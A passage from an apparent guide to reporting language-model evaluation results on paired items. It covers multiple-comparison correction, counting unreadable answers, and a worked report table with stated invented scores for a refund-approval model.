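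Making many comparisons also produces chance findings. Ten models form 45 pairs, and if all ten were equally good, testing every pair at a 5% threshold would still produce about two significant differences on average. *evalci* therefore corrects the p-values for all the comparisons made, including any that a researcher leaves out of the published table.

### Counting unusable answers

An evaluator can raise R without changing the model by leaving out pairs with an unreadable answer. Suppose 8 of the 100 pairs have an unreadable answer and 36 of the other 92 are right. Dropping the 8 pairs raises pair correctness from 36% to 39%. If the model gives unreadable answers mainly to long or confusing requests, the remaining pairs are also easier than the full set.

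The safest approach is to give these pairs a separate share, U, so that R + Y + N + X + U = 1. R is still the share of all pairs that the model got right. *GEB-Bench* (2026), a test of whether models recognise the same abstract pattern in different kinds of text, counts refusals and unreadable answers as errors. That rule is sensible for R, but the number of these responses should also be reported, because a developer might be able to fix them by changing the output format. *AuDiR* records cut-off and unreadable responses separately and states that there were none.

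Evaluators should also report the cases they failed to build. Lai and colleagues planned 260 quartets for one of their tests but could construct only 254 under their rules. They reported which six were missing and did not replace them with easier ones.

### A report for the refund model

The report below uses the results for independent answers within pairs. Its scores are invented to fit the equal-variance model, and the word and position effects come from the counterbalanced-question example. Brackets contain approximate 95% intervals.

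| Entry | Result | Wrong conclusion it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Test set | 100 pairs from 100 separate requests, one run each | That 200 answers are 200 independent results |
| Unusable answers | 0 of 200 | That a formatting failure is caution |
| Hit rate H | 90% (83–94%) | That the model mostly errs by refusing valid requests |
| False-alarm rate F | 60% (50–69%) | That a model with many hits can be trusted with money |
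| Both right, R | 36% (27–46%) | That the model decides 65% of requests correctly under both statuses |
| Yes to both, Y | 54% | That the failed pairs are random errors |
| No to both, N | 4% | That stricter and more lenient models with the same R are interchangeable |
| Reversed, X | 6% | That every correct pair shows the model following the approval |
| d′ and AUC | 1.03 (0.6–1.5) and 0.77 | That a better threshold would remove most errors |
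| Criterion c | −0.77 (−1.0 to −0.6) | That weak sensitivity is the only problem |
| Pair direction | 77% (68–84%) | That the model ignores the approval whenever it answers yes twice |
| Threshold | Probability of 0.5, fixed before the test | That H, F, R and c would be the same at any threshold |
| Wording and order | Log-odds shifts of +0.9 toward "yes", +0.3 toward the first option, +0.2 toward paying | That the whole lean is a readiness to pay |
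| Intended use | 90% of approvals valid, a wrong payment 20 times as costly as a wrong refusal | That the accuracy on balanced pairs predicts the results in the shop |

The last row shows that refusing every request would cost the shop less than using the model at its current threshold, even though the model's answers clearly depend on the approval.

Pair direction and AUC are equal here only because the invented requests have no case offsets. In a real test, pair direction would probably be higher than AUC. An evaluator who has only yes/no answers can't calculate either and should leave both out. Deriving an AUC from d′ would only repeat the assumption of two equal bell curves.

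If there is room for only one line, the four counts are the best choice. From R = 36, Y = 54, N = 4 and X = 6, a reader can calculate the hit rate, the false-alarm rate, accuracy, d′ and c. Comparing two models requires the results for each pair. *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* provides these results for all 19 models, so others can recalculate every figure or add their own model.
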